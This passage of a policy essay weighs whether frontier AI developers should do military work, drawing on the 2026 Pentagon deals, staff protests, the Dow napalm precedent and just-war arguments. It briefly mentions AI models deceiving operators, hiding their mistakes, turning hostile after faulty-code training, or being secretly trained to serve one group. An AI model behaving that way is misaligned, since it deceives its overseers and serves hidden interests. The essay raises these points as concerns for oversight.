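OpenAI kept its Pentagon agreement but revised it. Sam Altman spent the weekend answering questions on X and admitted that "the optics don't look good", according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. Days later, the company strengthened the contract's surveillance terms and excluded the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. Open Magazine's *'QuitGPT'* presents these changes as damage control after public criticism. Staff, users and journalists were all complaining at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much the employees contributed.

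Google's employees achieved less. In their April letter, they argued that Google could stay clear of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance only by refusing all classified work, because such uses could otherwise happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (quoted in The Irish Times, *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*, 2026). The argument is reasonable, because a developer can see little of what happens on a classified network. The Next Web counted more than 20 directors and vice-presidents among the signers. Google signed the contract anyway, and Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, was defending it the day after the letter. The contract allows "any lawful government purpose", according to *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026).

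In 2018 a staff protest, including a letter with several thousand signatures, made Google leave Project Maven. About 600 employees signed the April 2026 letter, roughly 0.3% of a workforce of about 187,000. Signing may also have felt riskier in 2026, because Google had dismissed dozens of employees in 2024 after sit-ins over its cloud contract with Israel. Google also had more to lose by refusing, because OpenAI and xAI were already on the classified networks and the Pentagon had just shown what it might do to a supplier that refused.

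### Staff who support defence work, and recruitment

The signatures do not show that most AI engineers oppose defence work. "We Will Not Be Divided" rejected only two uses, so someone could sign it and still be happy to build logistics software or cyber defences for the Pentagon. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 American AI professionals for a 2020 report. About a quarter felt negative about working with the Pentagon, and the rest were positive or neutral. The sample was small and the survey predates today's chatbots, but it was taken after the Maven protest, when one might have expected strong opposition.

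Employees who support military work have less reason to write open letters when their employer already agrees with them. Some have shown their support publicly in other ways, including Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, who became a part-time Army officer in 2025 along with other executives. He said Silicon Valley had a lot of patriotism that people had kept hidden. But senior executives are not typical employees, and their companies stood to gain from good relations with the Army.

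Good evidence on recruitment is scarce. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. That was before the dispute, so Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon cannot explain the difference, and a similar flow in 2026 would be weak evidence that the refusal attracted staff. A better test would be to compare the share of job offers accepted before and after February. The companies have these figures but do not publish them.

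Defence work also restricts hiring, because a security clearance normally requires American citizenship. A developer therefore cannot put a Canadian or Indian researcher on its classified projects, even one who is willing to do the work. This hardly matters if classified work stays a small part of the company, but if it becomes central, foreign researchers may find that the most interesting projects are closed to them.

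### Dow Chemical and napalm

Dow Chemical made napalm, a jellied petrol used in firebombs, for the American military from 1965 to 1969. Napalm brought in about half a per cent of Dow's sales or less, close to the share of sales that a large AI developer gets from direct Pentagon contracts. Students protested against Dow's recruiters on campuses across the country. At the University of Wisconsin in October 1967, police with clubs cleared a building that demonstrators had occupied, and dozens of people were injured. Protesters also called for a boycott of Saran Wrap, Dow's kitchen film.

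Dow's management kept making napalm despite the harm to its business, and said it did so out of duty to the government. The company stopped in 1969, when a competitor won the contract with a lower bid. It is hard to know whether Dow still wanted the work by then. The military kept using napalm, which it now bought from the competitor, much as the Pentagon replaced Claude within months in 2026.

Investors gave the protesters little help. A group of doctors who held Dow stock proposed restricting napalm sales, but the company refused to put the proposal to a shareholder vote. In 1970 the D.C. Circuit, which later heard Anthropic's case, told the securities regulator to reconsider its support for that refusal. Dow then allowed the vote, and less than 3% supported the proposal.

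Dow's sales kept growing throughout the protests, but the protests seem to have hurt its reputation for many years. In 1985, sixteen years after it gave up the napalm contract, the company began a national advertising campaign to improve its image. By then it had also been sued over Agent Orange, a herbicide used in Vietnam, so napalm was only part of the problem.

An AI developer is more exposed than Dow in some ways. A ChatGPT user can switch in a minute, whereas most of Dow's customers were manufacturers who needed its chemicals and had no quick substitute. Dow could also replace a chemist who refused to work there more easily than OpenAI can replace a leading researcher. If a few dozen leading researchers left together for a competitor, they could do more damage than a million users deleting the app, but no group departure like that followed the agreements of 2026.

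## Should frontier developers act as national-security contractors?

Dow's critics in the 1960s wanted it to stop making napalm, and its managers thought they had a duty to continue. AI developers have more options, because the same model can do many jobs and a contract can allow some and forbid others. Most people who argue about the choice hold one of four positions.

### Four positions

A developer that supplies *on the government's terms* sells its models for any lawful use and lets officials decide how to use them. The Pentagon wants this arrangement. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in February that it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (quoted in Understanding AI). Alexander Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska make a moral case for helping the military in their book *The Technological Republic*.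 xAI and Google are the developers closest to this position. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google had accepted it "can't veto usage" and had promised to modify its safety filters for the government (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

A developer that supplies *with limits* does military work but rules out some uses, as Anthropic does. OpenAI describes its agreement the same way, although it accepted the "all lawful purposes" language and the agreement's weapons clause adds little to existing policy.

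Some people want developers to refuse military work altogether. In their 2018 letter about Project Maven, Google employees wrote, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war" (quoted in The Observer's *Guess who the US military just recruited*, 2026). None of the five leading American developers now holds this position.

Others would leave the work to *a state laboratory or public body*. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control. Their proposal depends on the companies failing financially, but Anthropic's share sale in November succeeded. They want AI to be a public good and say little about weapons. A 2024 report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator made the security argument more directly. According to *A critique of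 the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024), the report proposed that the government build everything itself, from chips to applications, alongside private industry.

### Does the military need every developer?

The most common argument for acting as contractors is that democracies must defend themselves against states that use AI, and that if frontier models would help them do so better than anything else available, the companies that make those models should supply them. Karp and Zamiska, in *The Technological Republic, in brief*, take it as settled that somebody will build AI weapons, and ask only who will build them and for what purpose.

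It is less clear that the military needs any particular company's model. *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, an earlier essay by Schneier and Sanders, points out that users prefer the best model to the second, third or even tenth best only about six times out of ten. The Pentagon has also deployed dozens of open-weight models. But models that users rate similarly in ordinary use may differ greatly on specialised tasks. The National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos for cybersecurity even after the Pentagon had called the company a risk, so it evidently thought the model was worth having.

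The argument therefore supports having some frontier developers supply the military, perhaps three or four so that they compete, but it doesn't show that every developer has to. If OpenAI, Google and xAI are already on the classified networks, another supplier would mostly be a backup.

Supplying a democracy's armed forces also doesn't always amount to defending democracies. Just-war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how states may fight, separates the reasons for a war from the way soldiers conduct it. A democracy can start an unjust war or use unjust methods in a just one. A developer can't supply its model only for the wars it approves of, because the contract will usually outlast the current war and often the current president. It has to judge the military as a whole, including how well courts, Congress and elections restrain it. Schneier criticises Amodei for taking too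 much of this for granted.

### A debt to the country

Karp and Zamiska also argue that technology companies owe the United States their help. A 22-point summary of their book had 32 million views on X, according to Fortune (2026). Their argument needs three premises:

1. American technology companies owe their success partly to the United States.
2. Because of this, they owe the country something beyond paying tax and obeying the law.
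3. What they owe includes work on national defence.

The opening premise is largely true. The Pentagon paid for the network that became the internet, and federal money supported much of the university research behind modern computing. But AI developers have also relied on foreign researchers, foreign investors and text written by people all over the world, so they don't owe their success to the United States alone.

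The next premise is more doubtful, because people normally pay for roads and courts through taxes. Defence may be different, since it depends on some citizens risking their lives for the rest. It seems fair to ask for more than taxes from a company that is safe because other people serve, especially if its product could protect those people.

Even then, a developer need not repay the debt through a contract on the Pentagon's terms. It could protect hospitals from hackers, or test dangerous models for the government without charge. Selling something at a profit is also an odd way to repay a debt. AT&T's management of a weapons laboratory for no fee fits the idea of repayment much better.

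Karp and Zamiska's most persuasive argument is about soldiers. They argue that if Marines ask for a better rifle, the country should make it, "and the same goes for software". Marines have to fight even while the country debates the war, so a company's refusal may hurt them more than the politicians who ordered the deployment. This is a strong reason to supply missile defence, medical planning and translation, but a poor reason to drop Anthropic's two limits. Letting an agency compile profiles of Americans from purchased data does not make Marines safer, and a weapon that often misidentifies its targets endangers the troops next to it.

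Palantir has an interest in this argument, since it earns about half its revenue from governments. In *Can Arms Be Sold Responsibly in the Global Market?*, Byrne takes nearly the opposite view of defence companies. He tests the American arms industry on its environmental record, social equity, profitability and use of political power, and finds that it fails on all four. He also rejects the idea that national defence exempts the industry from such tests, arguing that many arms manufacturers have outgrown any one nation. Frontier developers, with their foreign investors and customers, are even less tied to a single country.

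### Can a supplier make military use safer?

A developer that does national-security work may be able to prevent mistakes and abuses that an outsider could not. This justifies a contract only if the developer gains real influence, uses it, and prevents more harm than its model adds.

Google is a discouraging example. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes Turner's attempt to change the company's Pentagon agreement before Google signed it. Turner spent vacation days drafting a 25-page framework that would have allowed missile defence but ruled out untargeted profiling and autonomous targeting without human control. A review body would have advised on contracts, and if executives overruled it, they would have had to disclose this to AI staff once a year. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asked for two senior policy staff to evaluate the framework, but Turner never received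 an evaluation. Google then signed a deal whose ethical language, by Turner's account, is not binding.

Turner concludes that a "seat at the table" achieved nothing. That may be too strong, since we can't see what Google's executives prevented in private, and Turner credits the company's ethics review with stopping a bid for a drone contract. But Google made that decision before it had signed anything. A developer has most of its influence while it can still walk away, because the Pentagon has little reason to make concessions to a supplier that won't. Many suppliers seem unlikely to walk away. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports interviews with people at commercial AI companies, nearly all of whom discussed ethics, but none of whom called the military's use of AI an absolute deal-breaker for their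 firm.

Technical influence is more plausible. The contract records Biddle obtained show that the Pentagon expects the companies to help shape how it uses their tools. An engineer who knows that a model invents details when a photograph is blurred can persuade a unit not to use it on photographs. The engineer doesn't need a veto to do this, and few officers would object.

It does require access. Turner worries that nobody on a classified network will be trained to check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs that it is deceiving its users. OpenAI's security-cleared engineers could in principle do this, but it is unclear who would do it under Google's terms.

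The government's terms could also make a model less safe. When Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply an unrestricted Claude, Understanding AI pointed to research in which a model trained to write faulty code gave hostile responses in unrelated conversations. Retraining Claude to comply with requests it now refuses might have similar side effects. Nobody has shown that it would, but a buyer of military software has good reason to want this tested first.

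### If one developer refuses, will another supply?

Turner opposed Google's agreement but accepts that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon anyway. Many people think this makes refusal pointless. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* calls this the "inconsequence argument", which holds that selling weapons to an oppressive or aggressive state can be permissible if the state's victims end up no worse off than without the sale. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, made a similar argument in 2014 after Hong Kong's police used British tear gas on protesters, saying the police could have bought it from the United States.

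#### When it is true

The existence of another willing seller doesn't prove that refusing to sell makes no difference. Christensen lists other things a seller would need to know, including how much the buyer wants and when, whether other sellers can meet the demand, what they charge, and whether their own governments might stop them. For an AI model, the list should also include quality and contract terms. If the replacement makes twice as many mistakes or comes with stricter limits, the refusal has made a difference.

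The Pentagon's replacement of Claude is a fairly good test of the argument that a developer's refusal denies the military nothing. In March, that argument was false. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) cites reports that American forces kept using Claude to process targets in Iran after the president's ban because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove. In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By September, the move was nearly complete. If the Pentagon had stopped using Claude at once, Anthropic's refusal could have denied the military something for a few months, but probably not for a year.

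Defense One's *‘If We Don’t Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will’ Is a Myth* (2023) criticises the Trump administration's use of that argument in 2019, when Congress voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Most weapons take much longer to replace than a language model. An air force built around American jets, for example, needs years to change its aircraft, pilot training and spare parts. The argument is therefore stronger for AI than for the arms trade.

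#### What refusal still achieves

A refusal can change the terms even when it doesn't stop the work. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance clause within days of signing, and it probably would not have if Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms.

A supplier's withdrawal can affect a buyer's plans for years. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had left Project Maven in 2018. That reluctance had limits, since the Pentagon reached an agreement with Google a month later. Still, a buyer that fears losing a supplier has some reason to avoid uses that would make the supplier leave.

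Developers could achieve more by acting together than separately. Just Security published a call for the leading companies to reject the Pentagon's demand collectively, since only a few companies make frontier models. But if three competitors each had an even chance of refusing, and decided independently, the chance that all three would refuse is only one in eight. The last company that hadn't refused would also be the most tempted to accept, because it could set its own price. And the Pentagon would still have open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

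A joint refusal might also raise antitrust problems. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had together stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. Developers who refused on grounds of conscience would have a better defence, because they wouldn't be asking for money. Even so, their lawyers would probably prefer that each company decide alone.

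#### Would it justify anything?

By itself, the argument would permit almost any sale that a competitor could make instead. Anthropic doesn't accept it in other cases. For example, Anthropic turns away Chinese-owned companies and loses the revenue, even though they can use DeepSeek or Kimi. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher, used the same reasoning to justify working on Chinese models, and it applies equally to engineers in Hangzhou and San Francisco.

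The argument that a developer's contract changes nothing, because another company would provide the same thing, also conflicts with the claim that the military needs the best tools. If a developer's model is so much better than the others that soldiers would suffer without it, another company couldn't provide the same thing.

"Someone else would have done it" can weaken an objection, but there must also be a good enough reason to act. Two thought experiments that Christensen discusses help to show this. In Bernard Williams's original, a soldier is about to shoot twenty villagers but will spare nineteen if Jim, a passing traveller, shoots one himself. Many people think Jim may do it, partly because the villager would die anyway. Victor Tadros changed the story so that there is only one villager and Jim's reward for shooting is some jellybeans. The villager still dies either way, but shooting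 now seems plainly wrong.

For an AI developer, revenue isn't a good enough reason to take part in something wrong. Preventing deaths could be. A developer whose model or engineers would make strikes more accurate has a much better case than one that simply expects its competitor to take the money. (Christensen notes that Jim means to kill the villager, while an arms seller usually only foresees the harm. That makes the seller's position somewhat better than Jim's.)

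Christensen adds that some harms increase with every extra supplier. People may reasonably feel insulted by a sale, taking it as a sign that the seller doesn't care what happens to them, even if a competitor would have made the sale instead. An American Muslim might feel this way if she learned that the company behind her favourite app was helping to profile her community. Christensen is writing about regimes that oppress their own people or attack others, and he assumes the sale does no good. A developer selling to a democracy's armed forces has to weigh this harm against real benefits.

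### Sharing responsibility for harm

Critics also argue that a supplier is complicit in what its customer does. They reason that a model will sometimes help an army do wrong, and that the developer could have foreseen it. Over enough years, the first claim is almost certainly true. But complicity requires an actual wrong, so a developer is not complicit merely because its model helped find a missile launcher that soldiers then lawfully destroyed.

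It is harder to settle how much the model helped. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that nobody can take part in another person's wrong without contributing causally to it. By that standard, a payroll assistant contributes almost nothing to a bad airstrike, while a tool that proposed the building as a target contributes a lot. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer similarly distinguished workers who make what soldiers need to fight from those who make what soldiers need to live. A general-purpose model can fall on either side of this distinction, so the developer has to consider the job the model is used for as well as the model itself.

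Companies often describe their part of a weapon as harmless. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team, discusses a Pentagon trial in which OpenAI's open models turned spoken commands into digital instructions for drone swarms. OpenAI said this use would have to comply with its policy, which forbids developing weapons. Whether the trial complied depends on whether turning speech into orders counts as part of the weapon. Shoker thinks it should, remarking that "the least AIish component of the AI weapons system is the trigger".

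Turner argues that not knowing what the military was doing doesn't excuse a developer, because "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". This is right when the company chose not to know. If Google gives up any say over how the military uses Gemini and also arranges not to learn about it, it can hardly use its ignorance as an excuse later. Secrecy has legitimate military purposes, but a security-cleared auditor could keep the secrets and still report serious misuse.

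The best reply to the charge is that commanders and elected officials make the decisions and know the facts. We don't blame a steelworks for every shell made with its steel. Many just-war theorists even excuse soldiers who fight fairly in an unjust war, because soldiers have little choice and can't judge the politics. That excuse is harder to apply to a company. A soldier who refuses to fight may go to prison, whereas Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after it refused the Pentagon's terms.

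The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) offer a more practical standard. They distinguish companies that cause a harm, contribute to it, or are merely linked to it through a customer or supplier. A linked company should use whatever leverage it has, and should consider ending the relationship if it has none and can't get any. A developer can meet that standard if it has enforceable limits or staff on the project, but would struggle to if it has accepted any lawful use, can't see how its models are used, and has promised to adjust its filters on request.

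Refusing military work does not guarantee a better result. If the military uses a less accurate model instead, and a strike kills a family who would have survived had it used the better one, the company's refusal contributed to their deaths, though it doesn't make the company an accomplice. Anyone who cares mainly about consequences has to take those deaths into account.

### Racing, honesty and whom the company serves

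The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* explains the concern about an arms race. If American developers work closely with the military, Beijing may conclude they are part of a national-security project and bring its own laboratories closer to the state. Washington would then do the same. This is plausible, although the Chinese army was already buying commercial AI, and chip controls probably worry Beijing more than a small software contract does.

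One developer's refusal would do little to reassure China if other developers continued national-security work. The objection is therefore a better argument for agreements between governments than for individual companies to abstain. A company can supply the government and still support such agreements. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested an international AI body, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites, that might include China.

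Government work might also make a company less honest about danger, because a supplier that comes to depend on the state may play down risks that would embarrass the government. But a company like Anthropic earns too little from direct federal contracts to depend on them much for money. Developers depend on the government far more for export permission, visas and antitrust decisions, and would even without a defence contract. Turner suspects that so few senior people at Google objected partly because they feared the Trump administration.

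Anthropic's public fight with the Pentagon shows that a supplier can still criticise its customer, but secrecy limits what even an outspoken company can say. If an engineer working on a classified network discovers that a model hides its mistakes from operators, other developers with similar models need to know, but the engineer may not be allowed to tell them. A contract could fix much of this by letting the developer report the model's faults with the military details removed. Shoker complains that companies keep their public military policies "vague by design", which suggests that some of them wouldn't ask for such a term.

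Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to benefit humanity, which is in tension with helping one country's armed forces. A defender would say that humanity is better off if democracies can deter attacks, and that a company can serve everyone while working mainly in one place, as a hospital does. This could be true of defence in general, but it is difficult to extend to surveillance, because Anthropic's limit protects Americans while its policy allows intelligence work on foreigners, who are equally part of humanity.

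Turner regrets initially asking for protections that covered only Americans, and later drafted terms with more protection for everyone else. A ban on untargeted profiling in any country would fit Anthropic's stated purpose better than the company's current limit. It would still allow agencies to investigate a particular missile engineer or terrorist cell.

### Concentration of power

The most serious objection is that AI could make it easier for people in government to seize power at home. Anyone attempting this has always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and many of them may refuse. If AI could do enough of their work, a small group could manage without them. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) treats Anthropic's demand for a human in the "kill chain" as a partial answer to this danger.

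Joining AI companies to security agencies could remove an independent check. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines the extreme case, in which one project does all Western development of artificial general intelligence. With no competitors, fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose wrongdoing, and it would be easier to train a model to secretly serve a particular person or group.

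A security official could reply that private companies might abuse AI too, and that a government without its own expertise couldn't stop them. This is a good reason for agencies to understand and test frontier models, but it doesn't require developers to give up their limits. Having several suppliers helps, but much less if all of them have agreed to provide anything lawful, because a president who wanted help with something dangerous would then need only a favourable legal opinion. Suppliers that can refuse, and whose staff can speak up, are better protection, though still imperfect. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* objects that the use of AI to choose bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO".

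A state laboratory looks attractive on that point because elected officials would be in charge. Schneier and Sanders would have Congress oversee the research while local or regional bodies ran the computers, much like water utilities. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories. But such a laboratory would also give the state direct control of the most capable models. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good for this reason, though it calls the question very uncertain. A government could reverse rules restraining such a project more easily than it could remove competitors.

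Forethought's researchers are more favourable to an international version. *AGI and World Government* argues that if there is a serious risk of the first such project becoming something close to a world government, a coalition of democracies should run it under a temporary arrangement, with benefits and guarantees for countries outside the coalition. *An international project to develop AGI* calls such a project the most desirable feasible option, but raises concerns about bureaucracy and concentrated power.

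Any state laboratory would also need skilled researchers to do its job well. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* raises the problem of tacit knowledge, the skills that researchers have but never write down. A government could take over the computers and still lose the people who have those skills. Schneier and Sanders would pay staff on civil-service scales and accept that some would leave. If the best researchers were among them, the laboratory could soon be running an outdated model while the military bought newer ones from companies.

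Others have proposed partial public ownership. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, which would give the public voting rights and board seats. Days later, President Trump said the government might take stakes as well. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that David Sacks, previously Trump's adviser on AI, objected that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. Both plans would give the government a financial interest in the companies without taking military work away from them.

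### A request for target analysis

Suppose a military command fighting a war overseas asks a developer for a model to read intercepted messages, informants' reports and descriptions of satellite images, then list buildings where the enemy may be storing missiles. Intelligence officers will check each building, and a commander will decide which to strike. Government lawyers have approved the plan.

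A developer that supplies on the government's terms agrees to the request and explains what its tests found. A developer that refuses military work declines, even if the same list might help soldiers avoid an ambush. Under the state-laboratory position, the government's own staff do the analysis, so no company has to decide whether to agree.

A developer with Anthropic's limits can also agree to the work in this version of the case. The work is foreign intelligence, and people choose and approve the targets, so neither limit applies. The limits begin to matter as the command changes its request.

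| The request | Government's terms | Anthropic's limits | Refusal | State laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 buildings a day, with a person approving each strike | Supplies | Supplies | Declines | Officials decide |
| 1,000 buildings a day, with a person approving each strike | Supplies | Allowed by both limits | Declines | Officials decide |
| The system picks and attacks targets by itself | Supplies if lawful | Declines until models are reliable enough | Declines | Officials decide |
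| The same analysis of Americans, using purchased data on millions of them | Supplies if lawful | Declines | Declines | Officials decide |

Going from 20 buildings a day to 1,000 may be the most dangerous change that Anthropic's limits allow. Ten officers working eight hours each can spend four hours on each of 20 buildings, but less than five minutes on each of 1,000. Suppose the model is wrong about 3% of buildings, and the command strikes every building the officers approve. If a four-hour check catches nine errors in ten, the command hits a wrong building about once every 17 days. If a five-minute check catches only half, it hits 15 wrong buildings a day.

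These error rates are invented, but the problem is realistic, because American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in a day using Maven. In both versions of the example, a person approved every strike. A limit that mentions only human approval therefore leaves out much of what makes that approval useful.

A developer could ask for better conditions before it signs: a test on old cases where the truth is now known, a minimum time for each check, records of what the model proposed, and a report to cleared staff after any strike on the wrong building. The Pentagon has some reason to agree. Its own generative AI task force called generative AI "a technology that will never be perfect" and urged commanders to use it only where it fits the job, according to Takshashila. None of these conditions would let the developer choose a target or stop an operation.

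Commanders might still object to a minimum time. If missiles are about to be launched at a city, four hours is too long, and a quick strike on weak evidence may be the lesser evil. An exception for imminent attacks would solve this, as long as someone later checked how often the command used it. If the Pentagon rejected even testing and error reports, the developer would have good reason to decline this job while continuing to supply translation or missile defence.

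Schneier would rather have legislators set such conditions, so that they bind every supplier and any state laboratory. That would be better than relying on each company's contract, but the Senate committee's proposals were still not law in early December. The EU's AI Act would not help a European developer, because it excludes defence entirely (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). For now, a developer that wants an officer to have more than five minutes has to ask for it in the contract.
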